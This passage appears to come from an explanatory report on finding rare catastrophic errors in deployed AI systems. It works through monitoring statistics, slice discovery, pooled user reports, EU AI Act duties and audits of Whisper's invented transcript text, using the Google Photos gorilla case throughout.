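Filtering by label alone does not have this gap. If a service handles 10 million photos a week, reviewers who can check 10,000 a week could look at every photo with a primate label. At that size, they should not use the face detector, because it saves some work but may hide the cases they are looking for. A larger service may need the detector, but its reviewers should also check a sample of the photos that have a primate label and no detected face. Naveed and colleagues similarly recommend sampling cases that a monitor did not flag.

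Reviewers also need permission to look at users' private photos. If only some users agree, the queue contains only their photos, so an error that mostly affects other users will be harder to find.

### A thousand false alarms for each true case

Instead of filtering by label, a developer can have a second model screen every photo for signs of a grave error. The screen's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless photos it does not flag. If one photo in a million is a true case, a screen with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity will almost certainly flag it. The screen will also flag 0.1% of the other 999,999 photos, or about 1,000 false alarms for each true case.

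The same screen can look excellent in a test. If the developer tries it on a million photos of which 100,000 show the error, it raises 99,000 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so over 99% of its alarms are correct. In use, only about 0.1% are correct, because the error is 100,000 times rarer than in the test. A vendor who advertises the 99% figure should also state how common the error was in the test.

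A thousand false alarms may be acceptable if the monitoring also finds a catastrophic error. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each photo can check them all in less than three hours. But if each alarm wakes an engineer at night, the engineer will soon stop responding. Fifteen of the sources in Naveed and colleagues' review report problems with alert quality or setting thresholds, including alert fatigue, in which engineers become desensitized to alerts.

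Reviewers can become careless. Someone who has dismissed 999 harmless photos in a row may well dismiss the next without really looking. The developer can measure this by adding known failures to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

A second screen with the same accuracy would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about one and still catch 98% of true cases, provided that the two screens make their mistakes independently. They probably will not, because two models trained on similar photos tend to fail on the same people, as the classifier and the face detector may. The developer therefore has to test the combination on known failures before relying on it.

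### When nobody knows the correct answer

Counting labels requires only the system's own outputs, but counting errors also requires the ground truth, which is seldom available once a system is in use. Nobody has recorded what each user's photo shows. In other systems, the ground truth becomes known only years later, or acting on the prediction prevents anyone from learning it. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid the loan. Fifteen of the 94 sources in the review report missing ground truth as a problem, and eight offer at least a partial remedy.

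The usual remedy is a proxy, a signal available immediately that tends to change when errors become more common. Examples are a fall in the model's confidence, a change in the kind of photos users upload, or a rise in the number of tags they delete. But users upload more beach pictures every summer without making the classifier less accurate, and a classifier can be confident even when it is wrong. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend comparing proxies with expert reviews or delayed labels for a sample of cases.

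Proxies work especially badly for rare errors. If a classifier's confidence averages 90% over a million photos and falls to zero on the ten worst, the average drops by 0.0009 percentage points. An ordinary change in the weather would probably affect the average more. A developer can use a proxy to detect that the service has changed, which is a good reason to repeat the tests for forbidden pairs. But a proxy cannot replace looking at the photos that carry a forbidden label.

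### When nobody recorded people's groups

A developer who wants to compare error rates across groups also has to know who belongs to which group. Companies often lack this information because some laws forbid collecting it, privacy rules discourage it, and many companies fear bad publicity, as Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*.

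One workaround is to train a classifier that guesses each person's group from other data, such as a postcode, and then count the guesses. The count is wrong when the classifier makes more mistakes in one direction than in the other. Suppose it recognises 80% of women but labels 10% of men as women. Among 1,000 people, 200 of them women, it counts 160 women correctly and 80 men wrongly, for a total of 240.

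Group-level estimation, which computer scientists call quantification, corrects the total and leaves the individual guesses alone. One simple version uses the formula

true share = (counted share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, or 200 women. A bank could make this correction separately for approved and rejected applicants, then calculate the approval rate for each sex. The bank needs a smaller set of people whose sex it knows, for instance from a voluntary survey, to measure the classifier's error rates.

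Fabris and colleagues tested how well several such methods estimate the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions from a model. In the experiment below, they gave the test data a very different mix of groups from the data used to train the estimators. The best method, SLD, repeatedly adjusts its estimates of the group shares and of each person's probable group until they stop changing.

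| Data | Groups | Average error when counting guesses | Average error with SLD | SLD estimates within 0.1 of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | Men and women | 0.382 | 0.055 | 84.6% |
| US criminal defendants | Black and white people | 0.541 | 0.169 | 38.5% |
| Taiwanese credit card customers | Men and women | 0.345 | 0.190 | 33.4% |

Counting guesses was nearly useless here, because its average error of 0.382 could make a large advantage for men look like an advantage for women. SLD did much better, but on two of the three data sets it missed the true gap by more than 0.1 most of the time. These were severe tests, and the errors would probably have been smaller if the mix of groups had changed less.

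In the imaginary photo system's gorilla cell, the gap between Black people and everyone else is 0.00025. The smallest average error of group-level estimation, 0.055, is 220 times as large, so the method cannot detect that gap. It can still supply the denominator of the error rate after reviewers have found the cases. If they confirm ten, and the developer estimates that the service handled 40,000 photos of Black people when it handled 50,000, the estimated rate will be 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 5,000, which is too small a difference to change any sensible decision. The method also protects privacy better than guessing each person's group, because two versions of it gave accurate totals while classifying individuals poorly, as Fabris and colleagues found.

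Even complete records would leave many groups too small to compare. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, looking for groups of patients in which one model was much better than the other at telling who would die. The main test data contained 50,650 admissions, but of the 158 groups listed, only cardiac patients showed a difference that was both statistically distinguishable and based on enough data. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over scored highest for vulnerability, a measure that combines the death rate with how much the models disagree, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

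That was a single audit of stored records. A weekly monitor would repeat every comparison 52 times a year, with fewer patients in each. With 158 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it would raise about eight false alarms a week. Engineers could require stronger evidence before each alarm, but they would then miss more real differences in small groups.

### Cumulative-sum charts and sequential tests

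Repeated checking causes false alarms even when monitoring a single group. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm each week has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. A stricter weekly limit reduces the chance of false alarms but lets small, lasting changes go undetected.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time. In each period it takes the measured value x, subtracts the level k that the developer tolerates, and adds the result to a running score S:

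Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when the score S exceeds a limit h. S never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot offset a later bad one.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applies a CUSUM chart to the gap between the groups that a model favours most and least. The chart adds up the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11 (a conventional 0.1 plus a small margin) and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.13 adds 0.02 per period, so the alarm comes in the sixth period. A gap of 0.25 triggers the alarm immediately, while a steady gap of 0.10 never triggers it.

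The evaluation used 21 combinations of models and data, from areas such as lending, criminal justice and education. Narla first adjusted each model to narrow its gap, then simulated the gap gradually widening 60% of the way back to its original size. For nine combinations, the chart raised an alarm within two steps of the start, because the adjustment had not brought the gap below 0.1. For five others, the alarm came seven or eight steps into the simulated change. The chart raised no alarm for the remaining seven. In one of these, the gap rose from 0.010 to nearly 0.13, but too late for the excess to add up to an alarm. Narla simulated every deterioration and set its size by a formula, so the results show how the chart behaves but not how often it would help in practice.

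Very small groups can also dominate the measured gap. One set of test records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the unadjusted gap fell from 0.857 to 0.361 when Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people. A minimum group size is sensible for estimating rates, but in a search for catastrophic errors it would exclude the people whose mistreatment is least likely to show up in any total.

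This chart could not detect a handful of severe cases. The imaginary system's gap of 0.00025 would have to grow 440-fold to reach 0.11, and until then the score would stay at zero. A developer could instead chart the number of confirmed catastrophic errors each week. If even one is unacceptable, the tolerated level must be zero and the first case must trigger the alarm, so there is no need to add up errors over time.

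Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compare two possible error rates after every observation. Suppose the developer would tolerate 1 true case in 10,000 photos in the filtered queue but not 1 in 100. The test tracks how many times more probable the results so far are under the higher rate than under the lower one. This ratio starts at 1, each true case multiplies it by 100, and each harmless photo multiplies it by about 0.99. If the developer raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the reviewers continue.

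With these settings, one true case among the first 160 photos triggers an alarm. After that, it takes at least two. The reviewers can stop if the ratio falls to 1/20, which takes about 300 harmless photos in a row. At that point, there is at most a 5% chance that they have missed a rate of 1 in 100. A sequential test can therefore respond to a handful of cases, as long as people confirm them and the filter has made them common in the queue.

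The rule of three also remains valid under constant checking until the first case appears. If the true rate in the queue is 1 in 100, the estimated upper limit falls below that rate only after about 300 photos without a case. The chance of this is 5%, whether the developer looks at the results once or after every photo.

### Monitors that compare averages

Amazon SageMaker Clarify includes a bias monitor. According to Narla, it recalculates bias measures on a schedule for each new window of live data and sends an alert when the confidence interval for that window falls outside an allowed range. Because it evaluates each window separately, it can miss a small excess that continues for months.

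An alert that fires only when the confidence interval for an error rate lies entirely outside an allowed range would miss a single grave error. If a system labels one person a gorilla in a monitoring window with 40,000 photos of Black people, the interval starts at about zero and overlaps any allowed range that includes zero. The alert would fire only after such labels had become common enough to move the whole interval above that range.

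*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more specific monitor for software that detects toxic comments. The monitor compares a new batch of comments with an older one on overall wording, attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty, the amount of toxicity it predicts, and the number of toxic comments it misses. A large enough change in any of these triggers an alarm and a model update.

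In a test on the Civil Comments collection, the overall wording had hardly changed, with a distance of 0.08 from the earlier comments against a limit of 0.30. But the share of comments that attacked someone's identity had risen by about 3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the model had risen by 1.2 points. Both changes triggered an alarm that a monitor of overall wording alone would not have raised.

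Both alarms depended on information that people had already added to the comments. The measures that needed only the text and the model's predictions all stayed within their limits. For live use, where labels are missing, Xin and colleagues suggest using signals such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead, but they did not test how well that works.

The measures that need no labels did better when the change was large. The researchers also took a model trained on one collection of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The model's uncertainty and predicted toxicity both rose enough to trigger alarms, but the change in overall wording again stayed just below its limit. After an update with 800 examples, chosen mainly because they were difficult for the model, it caught 85% of the toxic comments, up from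 71%.

DriftGuard would still miss a small number of severe cases. Its limit for missed toxic comments is a rise of 0.5 percentage points, or 33 extra misses in the test batch of 6,500. The limit counts missed insults and missed death threats equally, so 30 more missed death threats would not trigger the alarm. The developer could count missed threats separately and investigate every one, but reviewers would first have to find them, which again requires a filter and a severity judgement.

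### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the law, shows that the Act also covers providers based outside the Union if they put their systems on the market there.

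High-risk systems are either AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices, or systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and identifying people remotely by their faces. Annex III does not list sorting a consumer's photo album. The monitoring duties would therefore cover software that searches for a suspect's face in security footage, but probably not a service like Google Photos, even if it labelled people as gorillas again.

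Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan and in proportion to its risks. The article does not specify a sample size or statistical method. A provider that checks 10,000 random outputs a week could argue that it complies, although these checks might take six years to find an error that a targeted search would reveal in days.

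The rules on serious incidents suit catastrophic errors better, because they depend on harm and not on rates. A serious incident is a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

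If police detained an innocent person because of a false face match, that one case could count as a breach of fundamental rights, however accurate the system was overall. Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident to the national authorities once it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The provider usually has to report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was disrupted. Providers can't report errors that nobody notices, so reporting still depends on good monitoring or on people who complain.

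The Act also addresses the problem of unrecorded groups. EU privacy law generally restricts the use of data on race, health and other sensitive matters. The 2024 text allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they followed strict safeguards. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended this permission to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. That could help considerably, because a hospital or an employer often holds records that a software company lacks. But organisations that prefer not to know people's groups do not have to use the permission.

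The same amendment postponed the high-risk obligations. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, lists a 16-month delay, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring software, and a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

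## Finding catastrophic errors that nobody listed in advance

A list of forbidden pairs covers only the errors that somebody thought of. In 2023, auditors found that speech software had added a killing to a story about a boy and an umbrella, an error few developers would have listed. Such errors emerge when developers search for groups of cases with many mistakes, when users complain, or when outsiders read a system's outputs one by one.

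### Grouping cases by their features

Disaggregated accuracy requires groups that somebody has recorded, such as sex or age. Slice discovery forms groups from the cases themselves and then looks for groups in which a model does badly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a simplified version of one such method, Domino, to chest X-rays. It has six steps:

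1. A general image model, in this case CLIP, converts each X-ray into a long list of numbers. Images that look alike get similar numbers.
2. A standard compression technique, principal component analysis, shortens the list.
3. The program adds the probabilities that the model under examination gave for that X-ray.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the X-rays into a fixed number of groups, so that those in one group have similar features and similar predictions.
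5. The program computes the error rates in each group and compares them with the rates for all other X-rays.
6. People look at the worst groups and try to work out what their members have in common.

Only the fifth step needs the ground truth. The ground truth is usually missing in live use, but a hospital can still assign a new patient to a group found earlier and warn the doctor if the model did badly on that group.

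The model in the study detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Of 223,228 X-rays, the researchers used 80% to train the model, 10% to form 15 groups, and the remaining 22,281 to measure errors. They compared the discovered groups with 17 groups from hospital records, such as women, Black patients, and X-rays taken from the side. They did not compare Domino with rival algorithms.

| | Groups from records | Discovered groups |
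|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lowest to highest | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Groups whose accuracy clearly differed from the rest | 8 of 17 | 11 of 15 |

The gaps between discovered groups are much larger, partly because of how the method forms them. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged, so it was right for 98% of patients with an enlarged heart but only 2% of those without one. Because the clustering uses the model's predictions, it tends to group positive results together, and accuracy among them is the share of those patients who really have an enlarged heart. A developer could have learned much the same by checking how often a positive result is right.

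A group with 76% accuracy was more informative, because many of its X-rays showed pacemakers. The researchers retrained the model to do better on this group, and the average of sensitivity and specificity on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. But only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so a change of that size could be due to chance.

### How coherent the groups were

A group is useful to an engineer if its members share something that a person can name. For each group, Bissoto and colleagues kept the recorded attributes that were clearly more or less common in it than elsewhere. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes or other devices gave the strongest matches. Sex had a mild influence in five groups, and Pacific Islander was the only ethnicity that stood out in any group.

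The researchers' descriptions of seven of the 15 groups include the word "unknown", and one of the seven is only that word. Two groups with the same description, "support devices, unknown", differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity. An engineer who examined them would know that something was wrong but not what to fix. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in such groups to a specialist anyway, which is sensible because a hospital can act on a high error rate without understanding its cause.

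The researchers also tested the method on a planted fault. They added a vertical line to 80% of the training X-rays with enlarged hearts but only 20% of the others, and independently did the same with a hospital tag, so that the model would learn to rely on these marks. The method separated all four combinations of line and tag. This confirms that it can find large faults, since the marks were designed to influence the model strongly.

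The groups also depend on the image model used in the first step. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps stayed about the same size, but four of the 15 groups were now linked to lung disease, compared with none before. A developer who runs the search with one image model may therefore miss groups that another model would reveal.

### Why the worst slice may not contain the worst error

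Slice discovery normally ranks groups by error rate. A slice of 1,000 photos with three racist labels has an error rate of 0.3%, so it ranks far below a slice of 1,000 photos with 200 mislabeled terriers.

In the X-ray study, the model's accuracy in one of the two groups described as "support devices, unknown" was 91%, above the overall 87%, but it missed 85% of the enlarged hearts in that group. Accuracy stayed high because most patients in the group didn't have an enlarged heart. Bissoto and colleagues noticed such groups because they reported sensitivity separately. Reporting each kind of error separately is easy when there are only two, but a photo service with 1,000 labels has 999,000, since each label can be mistaken for any of the 999 others.

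The same thing happens in the imaginary photo system if a developer groups photos by the label the system gave them. The label is wrong for 7,443 of the 55,943 photos labelled "dog" (13%) and for 85 of the 1,055 labelled "gorilla" (8%). A developer who examined only the group with the highest error rate would see the dog photos and miss the 85 photos wrongly labelled "gorilla".

Reading a few mistakes from every slice is better than weighting each error by its entry in the cost matrix. Weighting would correct the ranking, but nobody has thought about the entry for an error that nobody foresaw. Ten of the 85 wrong gorilla labels are on photos of people, so someone who read 25 of the 85 at random would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one of those ten. This works even if no algorithm ranks the error, as long as the reader recognises it.

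Even so, a few scattered errors may never form a slice. The smallest group in the X-ray study had 223 images. If ten serious errors are spread across 15 groups of thousands of cases each, someone who reads a sample from each group will probably miss them all.

### Pooling user reports

Jacky Alciné could tell from his own photos that Google Photos' gorilla label was wrong. But a woman whose bank rejects her loan application can rarely tell from her own case whether the software treats people like her unfairly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many such experiences can be understood only when they are combined, and that reporting systems that don't deliberately pool reports appear to have had little effect beyond the reports themselves.

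Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turn pooled reports into a statistical test. Let m be a group's share of everyone who uses the system, and s its share of the reports. The test looks for groups with

s > β × m

where β is a factor that the administrator chooses. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that the group submits more than 20% of the reports.

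A group may also submit many reports because its members complain more readily. Suppose no group reports more than b times as often as the average, relative to the harm it suffers. Then a group that passes the test suffers harm at least β / b times as often as the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, that is 1.4 times. The administrator has to assume a value for b, because they cannot estimate it from the reports alone.

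Like the sequential tests used in monitoring, this one allows a check after every report. One version works like a bet against the hypothesis that the group is not over-represented. The stake starts at 1, and each report multiplies it by

- 1 + λ(1 − βm) if the report comes from the group
- 1 − λβm if it comes from anyone else

Here λ is the size of the bet. It lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adjusts it as reports arrive. If the group is not over-represented, the stake is unlikely ever to grow large. With 29 groups and a 10% overall risk of a false alarm, the algorithm raises an alarm when a group's stake reaches 29 / 0.10 = 290.

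For a group that makes up 10% of users, with β = 2 and the largest bet, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8 and every other report multiplies it by 0.8. If half of the reports come from the group, the stake grows by 44% every two reports and passes 290 after about 31 reports.

Dai and colleagues tried the betting test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Patients, doctors and manufacturers had sent the reports to a US government database. With β = 2, the test would have singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies that confirmed the risk to young men came later and used more data.

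In a second experiment, the researchers used records of about 183,000 rejected mortgage applicants at three large US lenders and simulated which of them would complain. They counted a rejection as harm only if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. They compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

| Who reports | Reports until the first alarm, β = 1.2 | Reports until the first alarm, β = 1.8 |
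|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | About 16,400 |
| Every rejected applicant | 519 | About 10,000 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | About 4,600 |

On average, the groups that the betting test flagged first actually suffered such rejections 1.65 to 1.98 times as often as the average applicant, so the alarms were mostly justified. A faster, less strict test did worse. When β was 1.6 and most reports came from people with poor finances, the first group it flagged had on average only 1.05 times the normal risk.

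Both experiments began with a known harm. The researchers suggest that an administrator would have known to watch for myocarditis because doctors had already published individual cases. The test can therefore identify which group an error affects, but someone must first learn of the error by reading the initial reports.

### Who reports, who does not, and who lies

If a group suffers harm twice as often as the average but is only half as likely to report it, its share of the reports equals its share of users, and the test misses the harm. Some people also can't report an error because they don't know about it. A suspect may never learn that face-matching software picked him out, and a patient may never read the notes that software wrote about her.

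Aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by a stroke or other brain injury, shows how these obstacles combine. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that aphasia often impairs writing and typing as well as speech. The people who depend most on speech software may therefore be least able to fill in a complaint form. The researchers surveyed seven people with aphasia, and six said that such software worked moderately or very well for them. After seeing examples of passages that software had invented, all of them were concerned. Users can be satisfied with a system because they have not seen its worst errors.

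Small groups also take longer to detect. Suppose again that a group submits five times as many reports as expected from its share of users. With the same β and the largest bet, the alarm comes after about 31 reports if the group makes up 10% of users, 380 if it makes up 1%, and 6,400 if it makes up 0.06%, the estimated share of people with aphasia.

A higher β lets the test tolerate more false reports made by honest mistake. Organised campaigns are harder to handle because the test assumes that reports arrive independently. In the 10% example, ten reports in a row from the group would raise the alarm, so ten people working together could trigger it in an afternoon. A company or a hostile crowd could also hide a real problem by submitting reports on behalf of other groups.

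A developer can often check a complaint about a wrong label against the photo and the system's logs, so a false report wastes only a few minutes. Reports of a possible catastrophic error should therefore go straight to a person, without waiting for the pooled test. It is much harder to check whether a vaccine caused an illness or whether a lender should have approved a loan, and the test is most useful for harms like these, which no single case can prove.

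The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts reports about any AI system, including The New York Times' discovery that Google's and Apple's photo apps could not find gorillas. Dai and colleagues exclude such catalogues from their method because the entries mostly describe striking single events, not many people's experiences of one system. Nobody can calculate error rates from these catalogues either without knowing how many people used each system. But a developer can read a catalogue before release and add other companies' failures to the list of forbidden pairs, which takes little effort.

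### The Whisper audit

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found a catastrophic error by reading the outputs of Whisper, speech-to-text software that OpenAI released in September 2022. They took interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with aphasia and a control group without it, and used human transcripts as the ground truth. They cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

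The researchers expected that invented text would usually change between runs, while correct text would stay the same. So they selected clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked them by hand. In one clip, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash.

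The check confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Some clips failed in both runs, so there were 312 faulty transcripts, which the researchers sorted by the harm they could do.

| Kind of harm | Share of faulty transcripts | Example of invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | 19% | The boy with the umbrella "killed a number of people" |
| False names, relationships or illnesses | 13% | A rescue worker suffers "critical shock" |
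| False authority | 8% | A Cinderella story ends with a web address |

Of the faulty transcripts, 38% contained at least one of these harms. Many of the rest were harmless repetitions. The count is probably too low, because the search would have missed any invented text that was identical in both runs. The researchers, none of whom has aphasia, judged the severity themselves.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. When the researchers matched the groups on age, sex, education and similar traits, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. Silence probably explains much of the gap. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group, and invented text was more common in clips with more silence. After the researchers accounted for silence and the number of words, the remaining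 effect of aphasia was small enough to be due to chance.

Word error rate, the usual score for speech software, would not have revealed the problem. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Writing "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins" counts as one error, and a reader will easily guess what the speaker meant. The invented killing adds a few dozen errors to a total of many thousands, but a reader could not tell that the speaker never mentioned it.

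Reading the transcripts exposed the fault because it was fairly common. About one clip in 190 had harmful invented text in its transcript, so anyone who checked 570 random transcripts against the recordings would have had a 95% chance of finding a case. If the rate had been one in a million, the whole audit would have had about a 1% chance of including one.

More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers also told the Associated Press about made-up text in Whisper's transcripts, in a story carried by Fortune (2024). Hospitals were already using the tool, and according to Mei and colleagues, a medical product built on Whisper had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits.

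### Later tests of speech software

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced invented text. In the spring, these clips had failed in 312 of 374 runs, so Whisper had improved on them. But they also tried 250 randomly chosen clips and found one new case of invented text. One failure in 250 is compatible with a rate of up to 1.9%, so this sample cannot show that the overall rate had fallen.

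Mei and colleagues, a team that includes the same researchers, tested six services on longer AphasiaBank clips, using transcripts from October 2023. They confirmed 56 inventions, all in Whisper's transcripts. Of these, 53 were in clips from speakers with aphasia, which is at least 1.2% of those clips, compared with 0.2% for the control group. The difference is much larger than in the first audit, though the researchers checked only some of the files by hand.

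Transcription models from more than one company clearly invent text. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three models from Nvidia on recordings of companies' earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of clips. The researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The first audit had weak evidence for its conclusion that the problem was specific to OpenAI. Five rival companies' services invented nothing on the 187 clips, but the audit's researchers had selected those clips for Whisper's failures.

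One of the seven, a modified Whisper called CrisperWhisper, shows that a system can pass a test on the cases that exposed a fault and still have the fault. Its developers' paper, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), reports that on the recordings used in the first audit, the model produced no harmful inventions, only repeated phrases on ten recordings. But on the earnings calls, it invented text in 21% of clips, and a language model rated more than a quarter of these inventions as severe.

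Recordings without speech remain especially difficult. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of a large version of Whisper and reduced its rate of invented text on such recordings from 87% to 27%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so the fault may also spread to those models.

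*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested several newer models, which combine speech recognition with a language model, on slurred speech and counted the transcripts in which errors outnumbered the words spoken. The share of such transcripts ranged from 2.6% to 27.9%, but the model with the highest rate got most of it from a stock introduction it added to its answers. With different instructions, its rate fell to 2.9%.

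### Language models as auditors

Reading thousands of outputs used to require a research team, but language models can now do most of the reading. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial products that listen to medical consultations and write the doctor's notes. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and had a model search the 565 resulting notes 12 times. Eleven of the searches were each for one known kind of error, and the twelfth was for any other kind.

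The searches produced 13,678 possible errors. The model dismissed more than half as unimportant, and two models then tried to refute the rest. The 618 findings they could not refute affected 31% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. The audit also found an error outside the published categories, in which a treatment that the doctor had explicitly taken back appeared in the notes as given.

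Two clinicians checked samples and upheld 32 of 33 findings. But one of them also examined nine errors that the models had rated important and then rejected, and considered all nine genuine. In a sample of possible errors, the models confirmed 9% when given a strict instruction and 79% when given a lenient one. The lenient instruction is safer when searching for catastrophic errors, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see an error that the model has discarded.

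### From a discovery to the list and the monitor

After confirming a new error, the developer should first work out what wider class of error it belongs to. Alciné found a Black person labeled "gorilla", but the entry on the list should cover labeling a Black person as any ape, and probably as any animal. A panel can then judge the severity of the wider error and set a limit for it, as for any other entry.

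A list of forbidden errors can miss catastrophic ones if its entries are too narrow. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collects the phrases that Whisper, a speech recognition system, invents most often, so that developers can remove them from transcripts. Barański and colleagues report that each model's 30 most common phrases account for 75% of its inventions on average. But the phrases common to all seven models include "okay" and "thank you", which people also say. A filter built on such a list would delete some real thanks and miss inventions that aren't on it, such as a killing that nobody mentioned. A rule against any text where nobody spoke is better because it also covers inventions that nobody has seen yet.

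The developer can use that entry to design a filter for the monitor. A voice detector can find silent stretches, and reviewers can listen to the ones where the software produced text. The developer can also transcribe a sample of recordings twice and send reviewers those whose two transcripts differ. This comparison requires no ground truth.

For medical notes, *Beyond WER* (2026) proposes deleting any high-stakes entry unless it comes with a quotation that appears word for word in the transcript. This would remove many unforeseen errors, but not those based on words the speech software invented, because the transcript would contain those words.

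The developer also needs new test cases that share the suspected cause, such as recordings with long pauses, because the developer will soon know the original cases too well for them to prove much. Finally, someone should run the new filter over any saved outputs to find people the error has already harmed.

That last search matters because, as Margaret Mitchell pointed out, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface among billions of users. She also told The New York Times that "it only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications". If each person's risk is one in a billion, the chance of at least one person being affected is 63% among a billion users and 95% among three billion. No test before release could rule out such a rate, because by the rule of three it would need three billion people.

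An error surfaces only if someone notices and reports it. If one in 100 affected people complains, the first complaint comes, on average, from the hundredth person affected. In 2015, the lack of further complaints made Google Photos' labeling of Black people as gorillas look like an isolated incident. A developer who receives a first complaint like this should assume there are other cases and search the logs for them.

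## How developers have responded after such failures

Google first responded to Jacky Alciné's complaint by no longer showing the label "gorilla". Other organisations have raised the confidence their software needs before it shows a label, retrained the model, withdrawn the feature or denied that anything went wrong. Some of these responses remove the error, but others only hide it from users while the model keeps making it, or move it to another label or other people. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an error has been removed or only hidden.

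### Blocking the label

Developers who use label suppression block a label from ever appearing, even when it is correct. In 2015, Google described this as a stopgap while it worked on longer-term fixes. More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported a test with 40,000 images, including many of animals. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. In 2023, The New York Times ran a smaller test of four companies' photo services, using 44 images.

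| Service and year of test | Search for gorillas | Other apes and monkeys | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2018 | Nothing | Nothing for "chimp" or "monkey", but baboons and orangutans found | Mostly found |
| Google Photos, 2023 | Nothing | Nothing | Mostly found, including lemurs |
| Apple Photos, 2023 | Only photos containing the word, such as a roll of Gorilla Tape | Mostly nothing | Found, including lemurs |
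| Amazon Photos, 2023 | Gorillas mixed with other primates | Too many results | Too many results |
| Microsoft OneDrive, 2023 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Google seems to have expanded its block between the two tests, since baboons and orangutans disappeared from the results. Neither publication explains why. One possible reason is that blocking a photo's most probable label can bring up the next most probable one. If the software wrongly ranks "gorilla" first for a photo of a person, "orangutan" may well come second.

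A test with 44 images is enough to detect a block, though it is far too small to measure the rate of a rare error. A service that normally recognised 97% of gorilla photos would miss three independent ones in a row only about once in 37,000 tries.

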